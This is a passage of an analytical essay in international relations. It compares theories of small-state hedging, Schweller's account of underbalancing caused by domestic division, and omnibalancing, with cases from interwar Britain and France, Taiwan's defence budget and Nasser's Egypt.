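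Kuik argues that small states need several partners because they want security, prosperity and autonomy, and no single policy can deliver all three. An alliance makes a small state safer, but the ally then expects a say in its decisions. He compares this to the "impossible trinity" in economics, which holds that a country cannot combine an independent monetary policy, a fixed exchange rate and free movement of capital. If a central bank cuts interest rates while money can leave freely, investors sell the currency until the bank gives up either the lower rate or the fixed exchange rate. Kuik supports his version with examples but offers no similar mechanism, so it is better read as a claim that trade-offs are common than as proof that no state can escape them.

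A hedger gives up the stronger protection that a full ally would receive and some of the rewards that a loyal follower might earn. Hedging can also fail as insurance. Korolev's *When Hedging Fails* (2025) compares Georgia and Ukraine with Malaysia, Vietnam and the Philippines, and attributes failure to changes in the uncertainty of the international situation, the protective options available to the state, and the prudence of its leaders. A state that keeps hedging after the uncertainty has gone may have no ally when it needs one, which weakens the argument that hedging is simply what sensible small states do.

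### How rulers choose which risks to stress

The domestic half of Kuik's model is meant to explain why states in similar positions hedge differently. Kuik distinguishes risks, which are possible harms, from threats, which are clear and present ones. Threats leave a government little choice about its priorities, but risks are numerous and none is pressing, so rulers choose which to emphasise and which to play down. Kuik and others call this process "riskification".

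In Kuik's account, what hedging states emphasise depends mainly on legitimation, meaning how a ruling elite justifies and strengthens its hold on power. Rulers can appeal to results such as growth and public order (performance), to elections, laws and the values they uphold (procedure), or to nationalism, religion or a leader's personal charisma (identity). All governments combine these, but they differ in which they rely on most. Kuik expects elected governments to rely first on procedure, and authoritarian or half-democratic ones to rely more on results or identity. He expects governments of ethnically divided countries to make less use of national identity, because it does not unite the population.

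A government's main justification for its rule decides which goal comes first. If a great power offers to pay for a railway while its coastguard begins to patrol waters that the small country claims, a government that has staked its authority on jobs will probably sign and describe the patrols as a matter for quiet diplomacy. A government that came to power on nationalist promises will find the patrols much harder to ignore, though they are equally dangerous in both cases. It may refuse the railway or attach conditions, and invite another power's navy to visit. In Malaysia, according to Kuik and Rozman, the governing coalition's interest in Chinese trade and the views of Muslim voters both discouraged open support for American policy in Asia.

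Every option has drawbacks, and the same justifications determine which ones rulers accept. Rulers accept a drawback if it leaves their main justification intact, partly accept it if it damages only a secondary one, and reject it if it undermines a major one. Kuik distinguishes trade-offs between policy areas (such as the economy and security), between internal and external affairs, and between the present and the future. The railway involves the first and third kinds, because it brings jobs now, while the dependence may show only years later.

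This explanation differs from omnibalancing, in which a ruler picks foreign partners for protection against enemies who might overthrow him, because even a secure government can need to justify its rule. A weakness of the model is that every government uses all three justifications, so a researcher can look at a foreign policy first and then find the justification that fits. A fairer test would identify the main justification from election campaigns and domestic policy before predicting how heavily the state will hedge. The model also implies that a change of government with no change abroad should alter the form of a country's hedging but not end it.

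A simpler possibility is that nobody planned the mixture. A defence ministry may court the Americans while a trade ministry courts the Chinese, without the two ever having agreed on a strategy. *Hedging as Risk Management* (Haacke and Ciorciari, 2022) cites work by John Hemmings that treats hedging as a possible result of this kind of bureaucratic disagreement. From outside, it would look much like the deliberate offsetting Kuik describes. Evidence that leaders knew about the contradiction and chose to keep it would help tell the two apart.

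### Rival definitions

Scholars disagree about which states hedge as well as why. Jürgen Haacke compared their lists in *The Concept of Hedging and its Application to Southeast Asia* (2019). Kuik classified most of Southeast Asia as hedging, lightly or heavily. Darren Lim and Zack Cooper counted only Singapore, Indonesia, Myanmar and Brunei, while Ian Tsung-yen Chen and Alan Hao Yang counted Malaysia, Singapore, Laos and Thailand. Only Singapore appeared on every list. Haacke found that the lists diverged more in the 2010s than in the decade before, and that even scholars with similar ideas of hedging classified states differently.

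In *Reassessing Hedging* (2015), Lim and Cooper object to counting activities as hedging when they require no sacrifice of security, such as trade with both powers. Nearly every country wants that trade, including firm allies of one side, so it reveals little about whom a country would support. Lim and Cooper define hedging as sending signals that make it unclear how far a state shares the great powers' security interests. A state that does this keeps its autonomy but gives up some of the protection that clear alignment would bring. On this view, hedging is fairly rare in East Asia, because states with American treaty alliances or serious territorial disputes with China have usually aligned themselves too clearly to send mixed signals.

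Haacke distinguishes risks from threats. Balancing and bandwagoning are responses to a threat, so he thinks Kuik is wrong to place hedging on a scale between them. In his view, a hedging government tries to reduce a risk before it becomes a threat. He proposes three criteria for identifying a hedging government.

He looks first at what leaders say. If they say a great power's conduct could harm the country, they are treating it as a risk. If they say it is doing serious harm now, they are acknowledging a threat. Then he looks at the armed forces. Ordinary surveillance and limited exercises with partners fit hedging, while a military build-up, or complex exercises against a specific enemy, point to balancing. Finally, he asks whether the state leaves it unclear what it would do if the risk became a threat. He would not call a government a hedger if it is working hard to secure one great power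 as its main protector, because it has already shown what it would do.

Haacke's criteria for hedging exclude some behaviour that Kuik's definition includes. Kuik counts seeking profit as part of hedging, while Haacke and John Ciorciari think the term should refer to managing risk, even if hedgers usually try to keep good relations with the state that worries them.

### One state under three definitions

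Marova, an imaginary coastal country, sells most of its exports to China, avoids criticising China abroad and is looking for other markets. Chinese ships have begun to patrol near its waters, and its government says the patrols could one day harm its interests. It has bought surveillance aircraft, holds small exercises with the American and Chinese navies, and has turned down an American offer of a defence treaty. It will not say whom it would turn to in a crisis. Marova is a hedger under all three definitions.

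Suppose that Chinese ships drive Marova's fishing boats away. Ministers announce that China is violating the country's sovereignty, and the army buys anti-ship missiles and practises repelling a landing. But Marova still exercises with both navies, criticises American as well as Chinese conduct, and refuses the treaty. Kuik would call this heavy hedging, because it combines open defiance on one issue with cooperation on others. Lim and Cooper would probably agree that it is hedging as long as the signals remain mixed. Haacke would not call it hedging, since the government has acknowledged a threat and is arming to meet it.

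Suppose instead that no clash occurs and the government's language stays mild. Marova opens a port to American warships and expands its exercises with the United States every year. Its exercises with China remain small, though trade and diplomacy continue. Kuik could still count this as hedging, as he does for Malaysia, whose defence ties with the United States are much closer than those with China. Lim and Cooper would see a steadily clearer signal and stop calling Marova a hedger. Haacke would probably do the same on his third criterion, even though Marova still meets the first two.

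| Marova's situation | Kuik | Lim and Cooper | Haacke |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild words, mixed signals | Hedging | Hedging | Hedging |
| Open accusations and missiles, mixed signals | Heavy hedging | Probably hedging | Balancing |
| Mild words, growing ties with the United States | Hedging | Moving toward the United States | Probably not hedging |

The disagreement over how to define hedging matters for explaining why a dominant power lacks a counterweight. Under Kuik's definition, Marova hedges throughout, even as it begins to arm against China and move toward the United States. Under the other definitions, these changes alter its classification, though at different points.

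### Does the concept cover everything?

Several critics think Kuik's definition is too broad to be useful. Haacke calls it a very large "residual" category because it includes every combination of behaviour between the two pure strategies. Jones and Jenne make a similar complaint in *Hedging and grand strategy in Southeast Asian foreign policy* (2022), and add that the literature exaggerates how strategic the supposed hedgers are. In *Not between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea* (2022), Jun Yan Chang notes that scholars have at some point identified every state in the Asia-Pacific as a hedger except, seemingly, North Korea. He argues that if China is not an imminent threat, it would be surprising if a state did not adopt some of Kuik's policies.

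Chang also asks how anyone could measure whether opposing policies cancel each other out. He does not accept that a state offsets closer trade with China by getting military protection from the United States, because economic and military dangers are separate problems. By his definition, a hedging state must manage risks and send ambiguous signals within each sector. This standard is demanding, but it rules out the easiest way of classifying every state as a hedger.

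Kuik replied in the 2020 article that hedging has three visible signs. The state avoids taking sides or stresses its non-alignment, shows both deference and defiance toward China, and tries to diversify or keep its options open. He wrote that a state balancing in 2020 would join American-led naval patrols or the Quad (a grouping of the United States, Japan, India and Australia), help to separate its technology and supply chains from China's, and hold exercises only with the United States and its allies. By these standards, he judged that Australia was balancing, Japan and India were close to it, and South Korea and the Southeast Asian states were not.

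Critics are wrong that Kuik's concept of hedging excludes no state, but it separates hedging from balancing much better than from bandwagoning. For Kuik, a state bandwagons only if it defers to the stronger power on every issue and accepts a subordinate position. He found that not even Cambodia met this standard, although its prime minister had offered to visit Wuhan at the height of the COVID-19 outbreak there and refused to restrict travel from China. Hardly any government wants to give up its independence entirely, so this definition classes almost every China-friendly state as a hedger.

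The narrower definitions have problems too. Haacke criticises another scholar's indicator, arguing that small states should not be expected to name a great power as a threat. But his own first criterion depends partly on public statements, so a government that privately fears invasion but speaks politely could be classed as a hedger. He knows that such language can mislead, so he adds evidence about forces and signals. Lim and Cooper avoid most of this difficulty, but they leave out much behaviour that policymakers care about, such as a treaty ally's growing reluctance to help.

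Kuik's work may be most useful if researchers keep his explanation but measure hedging more narrowly. If "hedging" means any failure to choose a side completely, saying that states hedged does not explain why they did not balance. His claim that uncertainty about threats and patrons makes states avoid commitments is an explanation, provided that researchers establish the uncertainty with evidence other than the policy itself.

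No definition of hedging covers a state that gives one power permanent bases and a promise to fight while cutting off military contact with the other. Nor does any cover a state that trades with both powers but takes no precautions, even if it sounds neutral. Kuik also excludes states that merely declare themselves neutral and stay passive.

A state that is sure of its enemy and its protector but still refuses to choose would contradict the theory itself, as would a state that is sure of neither but signs an alliance. Vietnam is an awkward case. It accused China's coastguard of sinking a fishing boat in April 2020, and it has no ally, since its 2019 defence white paper rules out military alliances. If Vietnam is certain of the Chinese threat, the matrix predicts that it will submit, yet Kuik calls it a heavy hedger. He could answer that China is not a principal threat in his sense, because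 it is also Vietnam's largest trading partner and a fellow communist state. That answer is consistent, but it implies that countries that trade heavily with a great power are very rarely certain of a principal threat, which makes it hard to find a state that could prove the theory wrong.

Whether a cautious policy is wise also depends on whether the danger is a risk or a threat. Haacke identifies hedging partly by how a government's leaders describe the danger, while underbalancing depends on how serious the danger really is. A government that calls a real threat a risk could therefore meet Haacke's criteria for hedging and be underbalancing at the same time. Its leaders may have misread the danger, or they may have seen it and been unable to agree on a response.

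## Underbalancing and divided politics at home

Governments sometimes fail to notice that a rival has become dangerous. In *Unanswered Threats* (a 2004 article, expanded into a book in 2006), Schweller argues that threatened states more often notice the danger and do nothing, and most often respond too weakly. He attributes this to domestic politics. To balance, a government has to win over rival leaders, raise taxes and perhaps conscript people who dislike it, and it may be unable or unwilling to do any of this.

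Waltz treats each state as a single actor that wants to survive. Schweller thinks this assumption works well enough for united countries, but that few countries are united enough for it to hold. In a review of the book for E-International Relations, R. McKay Stangler quotes Schweller's claim that "Structural imperatives rarely, if ever, compel leaders to adopt one policy over another." Schweller is a neoclassical realist, so he still starts from the distribution of power among states but uses domestic politics to explain how each state responds.

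### What the definition leaves out

In Schweller's strict definition, a state underbalances when it does too little or nothing against a "dangerous and unappeasable aggressor" that others cannot deter or defeat without its help.

Each of these conditions excludes a lot of behaviour. If concessions would satisfy a rival, making them may be good policy rather than underbalancing. If other states can stop the aggressor by themselves, a state that leaves the work to them is free-riding, as Luxembourg largely did in NATO. A country too weak to affect the outcome isn't underbalancing either, however badly it fares. A hedging state is underbalancing only if the power that worries it is an aggressor that no concession would satisfy.

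The definition also excludes other powers' weak response to the United States after 1991. Luke Herrington, in a second review for E-International Relations, quotes Schweller's view that other great powers do not balance against such a leader because they are too weak and, more importantly, because they think their own well-being depends on the leader's. Disunity in Europe may still have made a counterweight less likely, but by this definition France and Germany did not underbalance.

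Herrington wonders whether underbalancing helps to create dominant powers. Schweller does not discuss this, but his definition of underbalancing makes it plausible. While a state is still rising, its neighbours may be able to stop it, so a weak response counts as underbalancing. Once it is too far ahead for them to stop, the same response looks prudent, so a study of only the later period would miss the earlier failure.

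The most difficult term is "unappeasable." Schweller sorts rising powers by whether their aims are limited or revolutionary and by their willingness to take risks. He considers a risk-taking power with limited aims, such as Khrushchev's Soviet Union, the easiest to manage, and a cautious revolutionary power, such as Maoist China, the most dangerous. If established states mistake a revolutionary power for a moderate one, it makes more gains, but if they treat a moderate power as revolutionary, their hostility may make it revolutionary.

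Governments have to judge a rival's intentions early, and Stangler doubts that Schweller answers the charge that his argument relies on hindsight. Schweller admits that a state's conduct is a poor guide to what it wants until the outcome is known, yet he presents his framework as a tool for judging events as they unfold. He also defends Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, against the charge of naivety about Hitler, then a paragraph later accuses him of hubris for believing that he knew Hitler's intentions. A minister in 1935 could not be sure, as a historian can be, that Hitler was unappeasable, so a weak response in that year may reflect reasonable doubt as much as trouble at home.

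### Four domestic conditions

Elite consensus, one of four variables in Schweller's theory, is the extent to which policymakers see the same problem and favour the same remedy. French leaders in the 1930s fell into three camps. Optimists thought Hitler was only grandstanding. Realists thought only the threat of war would stop him. Pessimists agreed that he was dangerous but were willing to sacrifice Eastern Europe to keep peace in the west. Even without the optimists, the leaders would have had no common policy.

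Elite cohesion is low when leaders have lasting divisions, which may have nothing to do with the foreign threat. These divisions may be over party, religion or ideology, or between rival government departments. In late nineteenth-century France, republicans feared that a better-funded army would help royalists and the Catholic Church regain their old position. This dispute over who should rule France held down military spending against Germany. Divided elites may also disagree about which of two enemies is worse, or use the issue to win office. In the worst case, some of them work with the enemy against their opponents at home.

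Social cohesion is the solidarity across a whole population that leads people to accept sacrifices for one another. It weakens when people put loyalty to a class or an ethnic group before loyalty to the country. Schweller's example of a highly cohesive society is Paraguay in the 1860s. It was tiny beside Brazil and Argentina, but when it went to war with them in 1864, its army was larger than the forces they and Uruguay could muster together.

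The last variable is the vulnerability of the government or regime, meaning the danger that the current leaders or the whole political system will fall. France changed prime minister thirty-five times between the world wars. A government that expects to last a few months has little reason to start an expensive arms programme whose benefits will come under its successors, and citizens who doubt its legitimacy are slower to obey it. Some vulnerable rulers also fear the army they would have to build.

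Elite consensus and elite cohesion mainly affect a state's willingness to balance. Social cohesion and the government's hold on power mainly affect its ability to balance, because they determine how much it can extract from the population. Balance-of-power theory takes this ability for granted. Suppose two countries have the same national income, but in an emergency one government can raise a tenth of it for defence and the other only a fiftieth. Most measures of potential power would rank the two as equals, though one can spend five times as much on defence.

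### From a weakness at home to a weak response

Schweller links the variables in five causal schemes that lead to underbalancing. In the third, a fragmented society and a vulnerable government face a threat that could break up the state. As the enemy grows stronger, the government needs more money and more soldiers. Some groups refuse to contribute, because they do not regard the state as theirs or because they hope that the enemy will help them. Forcing them might start a revolt, which the new soldiers might join, so the government asks for little. The enemy notices the weakness and becomes bolder. At the extreme, Schweller expects surrender or civil war.

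Divisions among a country's leaders can also cause underbalancing. A prosperous country with a loyal population and a secure government could easily arm against a neighbour's new fleet, but it may not do so if half its ministers think the fleet is there to protect trade. Even if the ministers agreed that the fleet was a threat, parties that detested each other might each block a programme that would give the other control of a bigger army.

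Elite consensus favours balancing only when leaders agree that there is a threat and that balancing is the answer to it. Leaders can also agree on a mistake, and one of Schweller's illustrations is the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941. He argues that leaders who badly want to avoid war, Stalin among them, tend to interpret information in ways that make war seem unlikely. Few people around Stalin dared to contradict him.

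### Britain and France between the wars

Britain had fought Germany only twenty years earlier, so its slowness to respond to Hitler is one of Schweller's most important cases. He argues that British leaders put stability at home ahead of security abroad. They feared that returning to continental alliances would make domestic policy depend on other countries' quarrels. The First World War had exhausted the country, and voters suffering from the Depression wanted social programmes and resisted higher military spending. Britain did strengthen its air force and anti-aircraft defences against German bombers, but Schweller treats this as a half measure.

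British leaders eventually agreed that Germany was a threat, but they split over the remedy. One faction wanted a more active form of appeasement, while Winston Churchill's faction wanted an alliance with France and the Soviet Union. Electoral interest reinforced the split, since Chamberlain had staked his political success on a peaceful settlement. Schweller concludes from the British case that leaders may agree about a threat and still underbalance, mainly because of disagreement about the remedy and fear for the domestic order.

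Christensen and Snyder interpret much the same facts as buck-passing. Britain's strong home air force and small army are consistent with a government that expected France to hold off Germany on land. Another familiar defence of Chamberlain is that appeasement gave Britain time to rearm. Britain's air defences were much stronger in 1940 than in 1938, but Germany used the same time to complete its western fortifications.

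British policy in the spring of 1939 offers a way to compare these accounts. German troops occupied Prague in March, and within weeks Britain had guaranteed Poland's independence and announced conscription. British society, the party system and the prime minister were the same as in February. Only the evidence about Hitler had changed, so the shift in policy fits Walt's theory. Schweller could reply that the occupation created the consensus that had been missing. That is probably true, but it means the threat produced the consensus, and domestic politics explains the delay better than it explains the eventual response.

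Schweller describes France as "[p]aralyzed by elite fragmentation". In his view, class and ideological hatred, short-lived governments and a split into three camps over Hitler left it unable to choose sides and build a reliable alliance system. French policy combined elements of balancing, buck-passing, bandwagoning and appeasement. Elite fragmentation is the main cause here, with deep social divisions behind it.

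French decisions in 1938 and 1939 followed what Britain was offering, and this timing fits Christensen and Snyder's explanation better than Schweller's. Polarisation also did not always prevent rearmament. In September 1936 Léon Blum's left-wing government, which much of the French right loathed, began the largest French arms programme of the decade up to then. But Schweller better explains why French policy was incoherent. France had promised to defend Czechoslovakia and Poland with an army organised to hold the French frontier. A government that was simply leaving the fighting to others would have had no reason to make such promises, and a united one would probably have noticed that its army was not suited to keeping them.

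### France before 1914

The French case before the First World War is better designed, because the country and its rival stay the same while politics at home change. Schweller divides it at 1898. From 1877 until then, French elites were split into at least six groups: royalists and republicans, supporters of the Church and anticlericals, and supporters and opponents of colonial expansion. Meanwhile, Germany's chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, was building alliances that isolated France. Disputes among the factions blocked higher defence spending, and French governments avoided anything that might upset stability at home. After 1898 the royalists and the Church lost their influence over the elite, so republicans had less to fear from a strong army. Colonial expansion slowed and the economy grew quickly. France could then raise more money for defence without endangering the regime, and it balanced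 more effectively.

Elite cohesion matters most in Schweller's account, but France's most important act of balancing, its 1894 alliance with Russia, came while the French factions were still fighting. Germany had let its own treaty with Russia lapse in 1890, and a structural realist would say that France acquired an ally as soon as one became available. French conscription also fits Schweller's account poorly. In 1905, with the republicans firmly in control, France cut military service from three years to two, though it also abolished many exemptions. It restored the third year in 1913, when Germany was enlarging its army.

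Domestic division still helps explain why arming was so contentious in France before 1898. An alliance with the tsar needed no new taxes and gave no French faction an army to use against the others, so it was easier to agree on. Schweller's theory may therefore fit internal balancing better than external balancing, at least where the choice of ally does not divide the country.

### The war against Paraguay

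Schweller's only case outside Europe is the War of the Triple Alliance (1864–70). Francisco Solano López, Paraguay's ruler, resented Brazil's invasion of Uruguay and wanted Paraguay to have a larger role in the region. He attacked Brazil in 1864 and invaded Argentina the following year. Schweller applies his third scheme to the war, arguing that fragmented societies and insecure governments had left Argentina and Brazil poorly prepared, which tempted Paraguay to expand. He thinks Paraguay could probably have defeated them but for its "inept diplomacy, military strategy, and battlefield tactics". Its worst error was invading Argentina, which López thought was still as divided as it had been between 1852 and 1861. The invasion led Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay to form the alliance that destroyed him.

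One reviewer, Stangler, calls this chapter the book's weakest and thinks the scheme fits imperfectly. The other, Herrington, objects that Schweller spends too much of it on Paraguay, the expanding state, and too little on Brazil and Argentina, the supposed underbalancers. A simpler explanation is that Brazil and Argentina, both very large, saw little danger in a small country and worried more about each other. Domestic division would then not be needed to explain why they misjudged López. Their quick response supports this view, since they signed the alliance in May 1865, only weeks after the invasion.

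Later events are better evidence for Schweller. Several Argentine provinces resisted conscription and some rebelled, so the government had to bring troops home from the front. Fragmentation reduced the force Argentina could field, though it did not stop the country from choosing to balance.

Paraguay had the cohesion that Schweller's theory treats as an advantage, and its leader, López, used it to start a ruinous war. Schweller believes that López's extreme nationalism kept him from seeing that his neighbours were uniting. Cohesion lets a country act on its leaders' judgement but does not improve that judgement. The book's last chapter presents the fascist state as the best example of a state built to mobilise its people, which is an uncomfortable choice even though, as Stangler notes, Schweller is not recommending fascism.

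### Many parts that are hard to measure

In a 2007 review, the political scientist Evan Resnick called the book "insightful and elegantly written". The theory is hard to test, though. It has four variables and five schemes, and researchers must decide how to code each variable, such as whether a country's elites had a consensus. American leaders in the Cold War agreed that the Soviet Union was hostile but argued for decades about how dangerous it was and what to do, so a researcher could code them as having a consensus or as lacking one.

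Researchers who know how a state responded are likely to code its politics to match unless they set their coding rules beforehand. For example, they might infer that American leaders had a consensus because the United States balanced. The three French camps show the same problem. Their dispute over Hitler suggests a lack of consensus, but Herrington discusses it under elite cohesion. Perhaps both labels fit, but then consensus and cohesion are not separate causes that a study could weigh against each other.

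The number of variables makes the problem worse. Four variables, each either favourable or unfavourable, can combine in sixteen ways, and only the combination with all four favourable clearly predicts vigorous balancing. If one unfavourable variable were enough to cause underbalancing, the theory would predict it almost everywhere, because nearly every country has some serious division. If it takes more than one, a researcher needs to know how many, and which.

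A fair test would first measure division with evidence unrelated to the foreign threat, such as how long governments last, how much tax they collect, and whether the main parties accept one another's right to govern. It would also include divided countries that balanced, such as France and Italy. Both had short-lived governments and large communist parties loyal to Moscow, yet both joined NATO in 1949. American money and protection made balancing easier for them, which suggests that outside help can partly make up for weakness at home. Schweller chose his cases mostly to show how underbalancing happens. They do that well, but they are weak evidence of how often divided states fail to balance.

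### Is it still realism?

Realists were already arguing over domestic politics when Schweller's article appeared. In *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, Legro and Moravcsik (1999) accused some of the best-known realists of defending realism by giving up what made it distinctive. E. H. Carr, Hans Morgenthau and Waltz had emphasised material power and played down the independent influence of democracy, ideology and law. According to Legro and Moravcsik, the newer realists used those influences to explain awkward cases, and then treated them as more important than power. That left what Legro and Moravcsik call "minimal realism", which assumes little beyond anarchy and rational states, both of which many non-realists also accept.

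"Is Anybody Still a Realist?", by Jeffrey Legro and Andrew Moravcsik, contrasts realism with three rival schools. Liberal theories explain policy by what groups within a society want and how the state represents them, epistemic theories by shared beliefs, and institutionalist theories by international rules and organisations. The factors in Schweller's later theory are easy to classify this way. Elite consensus is a shared belief, while social cohesion and the vulnerability of governments concern relations between state and society. A critic could therefore call *Unanswered Threats* a liberal and epistemic theory of why realist predictions fail.

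Schweller argues that "systemic pressures are filtered through intervening domestic variables". Power comes first in this chain, since a divided country can underbalance only if there is a powerful aggressor. By realist standards, its response is too weak if a united state would have done more. Realists can add that states suffer for ignoring the balance of power, as France did in 1940.

This answers the charge that power has dropped out of the explanation. It is less convincing as a defence of the theory's distinctiveness, because a liberal could accept every step of the argument. Whether the theory is called realist matters little to whether it is true. But Legro and Moravcsik also make a practical complaint, that realists mostly test their explanations against Waltz's and seldom against those of other schools. Schweller's theory is clearly better than a version of balance-of-power theory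 in which every threatened state responds at once. Its advantage is smaller over an account in which France had to wait for Russia to become available, or in which British leaders were unsure about Hitler until March 1939.

### Taiwan's defence budget

Taiwan is a good modern test because the threat it faces is large, close and has been growing for decades. China claims the island and does not rule out taking it by force. According to Brookings' *Defense in a democracy*, Taiwan's defence budget stayed at about $10 billion a year from 1998 to 2016, while China's grew sixfold between 2000 and 2013. Taiwan's spending then roughly doubled in the decade after 2016, but China's yearly increase is usually larger than Taiwan's whole budget.

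The Stanford working paper *Threats, Alliances, and Electorates* attributes the earlier stagnation to Taiwan's transition to democracy. Voters wanted money spent on other things, more people could block a budget, and politicians had stronger incentives to shift the burden to the United States, Taiwan's main protector. Shifting the burden this way is free-riding, which in this case grows out of electoral politics.

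Taiwan's changes of government help to separate the other causes.

| Years | Control of the presidency and the legislature | Defence spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000–2008 | Rival camps | Flat |
| 2008–2016 | One party, the Kuomintang | Flat |
| 2016–2024 | One party, the Democratic Progressive Party | Rising |
| Since 2024 | Rival camps | Special budget cut in 2026 |

Divided government could explain the first and last rows, but not the years from 2008 to 2016, when the Kuomintang could have passed larger budgets and chose not to. The party was pursuing better relations with China and saw less need for arms, so the obstacle in those years was disagreement about the threat. Spending rose once a more wary party controlled both branches. China also put more military pressure on Taiwan after 2016, which may account for part of the rise, but a growing threat alone does not explain why spending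 had stayed flat while China's budget grew sixfold.

The 2026 dispute involved both kinds of division. Taiwan's government wanted a special budget of $40 billion, while opposition legislators at first preferred $12 billion. *Between Beijing and the Budget* (Liao and Marcrum, 2026) describes how the legislature blocked the plan for six months, then passed $25 billion on May 8, days before a summit between the American and Chinese presidents. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, criticised the strict earmarking of the money for American weapons for neglecting the Taiwanese innovation needed for a "porcupine" strategy, which aims to make an invasion too painful to attempt. Taiwan ended up with a large increase in arms, but later and in a less useful form than its government had wanted. This is closer to Schweller's description of inefficient balancing than to a simple refusal to balance.

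But Taiwan underbalances in Schweller's strict sense only if China is unappeasable, and Taiwanese politicians disagree about whether it is. RealClearWorld's *Taiwan's Defense Budget Dilemma* (2026) interprets the deadlock as a sign that some Taiwanese prefer political accommodation with China to armed confrontation. A smaller budget may be sensible if they are right that a tolerable accommodation is possible. Otherwise, Taiwan is a clear case of underbalancing caused by a lack of elite consensus. Schweller's theory can explain the deadlock in either case, but it cannot show whether the deadlock is a mistake.

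Researchers have also used neoclassical realism to explain American policy toward China, as Foulon (2019) did for the years from 1991 to 2015. Zhou and Chen (2023), in *The Russo-Ukraine War and the Perceived Global Power Shift*, argue that Russia's invasion of Ukraine sharpened American fears of a Chinese attack on Taiwan and sped up a policy change that was already under way. In their account, perceptions at home strengthened the response to a rival. Many observers describe a consensus on China in Washington, one of the few subjects on which the two parties are supposed to agree. Lin and Ralston (2026) question whether it exists, and ask which Americans find China threatening and by how much. If the parties do agree, the United States shows that leaders who are divided on most subjects can still unite against a rival, and that elite consensus matters more than elite cohesion. If they do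 not, Schweller's theory has to explain why so divided a country competes with China as hard as it does.

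## Rulers who fear domestic enemies more than foreign ones

Schweller treats a government's fear of losing power as one of several conditions that weaken its response to a foreign threat. Steven David, an American political scientist, gave that fear a much larger role in a 1991 article, arguing that leaders in what was then called the Third World choose foreign partners mainly to stay in power. He called this omnibalancing, because such leaders have to balance against every threat at once, including those at home.

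David kept much of realism, including the views that survival comes first and that force may settle any dispute. But he thought anarchy existed inside many countries as well as between them. He counted at least 183 successful coups and 174 failed ones in the Third World between 1945 and mid-1985. Foreign governments played a significant part, for or against the plotters, in only about a tenth of them. Many leaders had seized power themselves, had little legitimacy among their citizens, and stood to lose a great deal more if they lost it. David therefore made the leader, rather than the state, the unit of his theory. In his view, such leaders will put their own safety ahead of their country's security and their people's welfare.

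In David's account, a ruler ranks the threats he faces and asks which outside power will help him most against the worst ones. He may appease a lesser enemy to get that help, even if the lesser enemy is a foreign power backing the greater one.

Suppose that in any year a neighbour has a 5 percent chance of toppling a ruler and plotters at home have a 30 percent chance. Power A offers a treaty that cuts the first risk to 1 percent and leaves the second unchanged. Power B, which arms the neighbour, offers money and police trainers that cut the domestic risk to 10 percent, but it demands concessions that raise the risk from the neighbour to 10 percent. If the dangers are independent, the ruler has a 69 percent chance of staying in power for the year with A (0.99 × 0.70) and an 81 percent chance with B (0.90 × 0.90), so he sides with B. His citizens might prefer A, because an invasion would hurt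 them far more than a coup. If the domestic risk were only 2 percent whichever power he chose, A would be the better partner and Walt's theory would be enough to explain his choice.

David's best-known case is Ethiopia. The Soviet Union armed Somalia, which claimed part of Ethiopia, and backed secessionists in the Ethiopian province of Eritrea. The United States, Ethiopia's ally, supplied enough weapons to deal with Somalia but not enough to defeat the Eritreans. In 1977 Ethiopia's ruler, Mengistu Haile Mariam, aligned with the Soviet Union instead. David argues that Mengistu was appeasing a secondary threat, the Soviet Union, to fight the two primary ones, Somalia and the Eritrean secessionists, and that this was not bandwagoning.

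*Balance of Power in the Third World* (2007), an essay on David's theory, raises two good objections. First, if Somalia and the Eritreans depended on Soviet help, the Soviet Union may have been the main threat, and Mengistu bandwagoned with it. Second, both enemies wanted to take land from Ethiopia, whoever ruled it, while the threats to Mengistu himself came from the army and rival revolutionaries. David replies to the second objection that Mengistu could not have stayed in power without settling the Eritrean war. Soviet arms helped him drive out the Somalis in 1978, but the Eritreans fought on and won in 1991, the year he fled.

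### Egypt between taxes and allies

Barnett and Levy (1991) argue in *Domestic sources of alliances and alignments* that a government's mix of internal and external balancing depends on the foreign threat, its own stability, and how much it can collect without harming the economy or angering its supporters. They studied Egypt from 1962, soon after its union with Syria collapsed, to its war with Israel in October 1973.

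Gamal Abdel Nasser's regime promised in its 1962 charter "to raise both consumption and investment at the same time", according to MERIP's *Egypt's Transition Under Nasser* (1982). Taxes heavy enough to pay for a modern army would have broken that promise. The state had just nationalised many of the largest firms, so it already owned much of the wealth it might have taxed. Taxes on everyday goods would have raised prices for the poor, whom the regime claimed to serve.

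Conscription was risky too, because a bigger army gives its officers more power, and Nasser had come to power in an officers' coup. Barnett and Levy note that most European great powers had a similar fear after Napoleon's defeat, and returned to small professional armies partly because they thought mass armies might start revolutions.

Cooper, in the introduction to *The Transformation of Egypt*, describes several million people filling the streets in June 1967 to demand that Nasser return after he resigned over a catastrophic defeat by Israel. In January 1977, several hundred thousand protested against his successor, Anwar Sadat, after the government tried to raise the prices of basic goods. The second protest came after the years that Barnett and Levy studied, but the contrast suggests that an Egyptian ruler could survive losing a war more easily than raising consumer prices.

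Foreign help put much less strain on the regime at home. From 1955 Egypt paid for Soviet weapons partly with cotton and partly with long-term, low-interest loans. It lost 80 percent of its weapons in the 1967 war, and the Soviet Union replaced them free of charge. Egypt got other arms at half price, with ten to fifteen years to pay in its own currency at about 2.5 percent interest. Barnett and Levy put the arms it received at $424 million for 1963–66 and $2,231 million for 1967–73, about three times as much a year. Cash came from Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Libya, which pledged $260 million a year at a summit in Khartoum in August 1967. A Middle East Forum review of Gil Feiler's book on Egypt and the Gulf oil states puts the oil states' aid to Egypt at $14 billion between 1967 and 1985.

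Before 1967 the Egyptian regime had few serious opponents and could manage with modest help. Its net foreign borrowing fell from £E83 million in 1963–64 to £E57 million in 1966–67. The 1967 defeat made Israel a much greater danger and damaged the military regime's main claim to competence. Egypt then drew on every source of support it had. Its defence spending rose almost ninefold in dollar terms after 1967, so help from allies did not simply replace Egypt's own effort. That help let the regime keep fighting without making Egyptians pay the whole cost.

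By the early 1970s Soviet help had become more expensive. Egypt owed the Soviet Union $1.7 billion for weapons and $380 million for other things when Sadat took over. It also had to feed, clothe and pay the Soviet troops who came to defend it. The Soviet Union began asking for hard currency, as it was on better terms with the United States and knew that Arab oil states could pay. Egypt's budget deficit, excluding most defence spending, rose from £E194 million in 1971 to £E315 million in 1972. Protesters filled the streets, and a group of officers planned to arrest Sadat because he neither fought Israel nor made peace.

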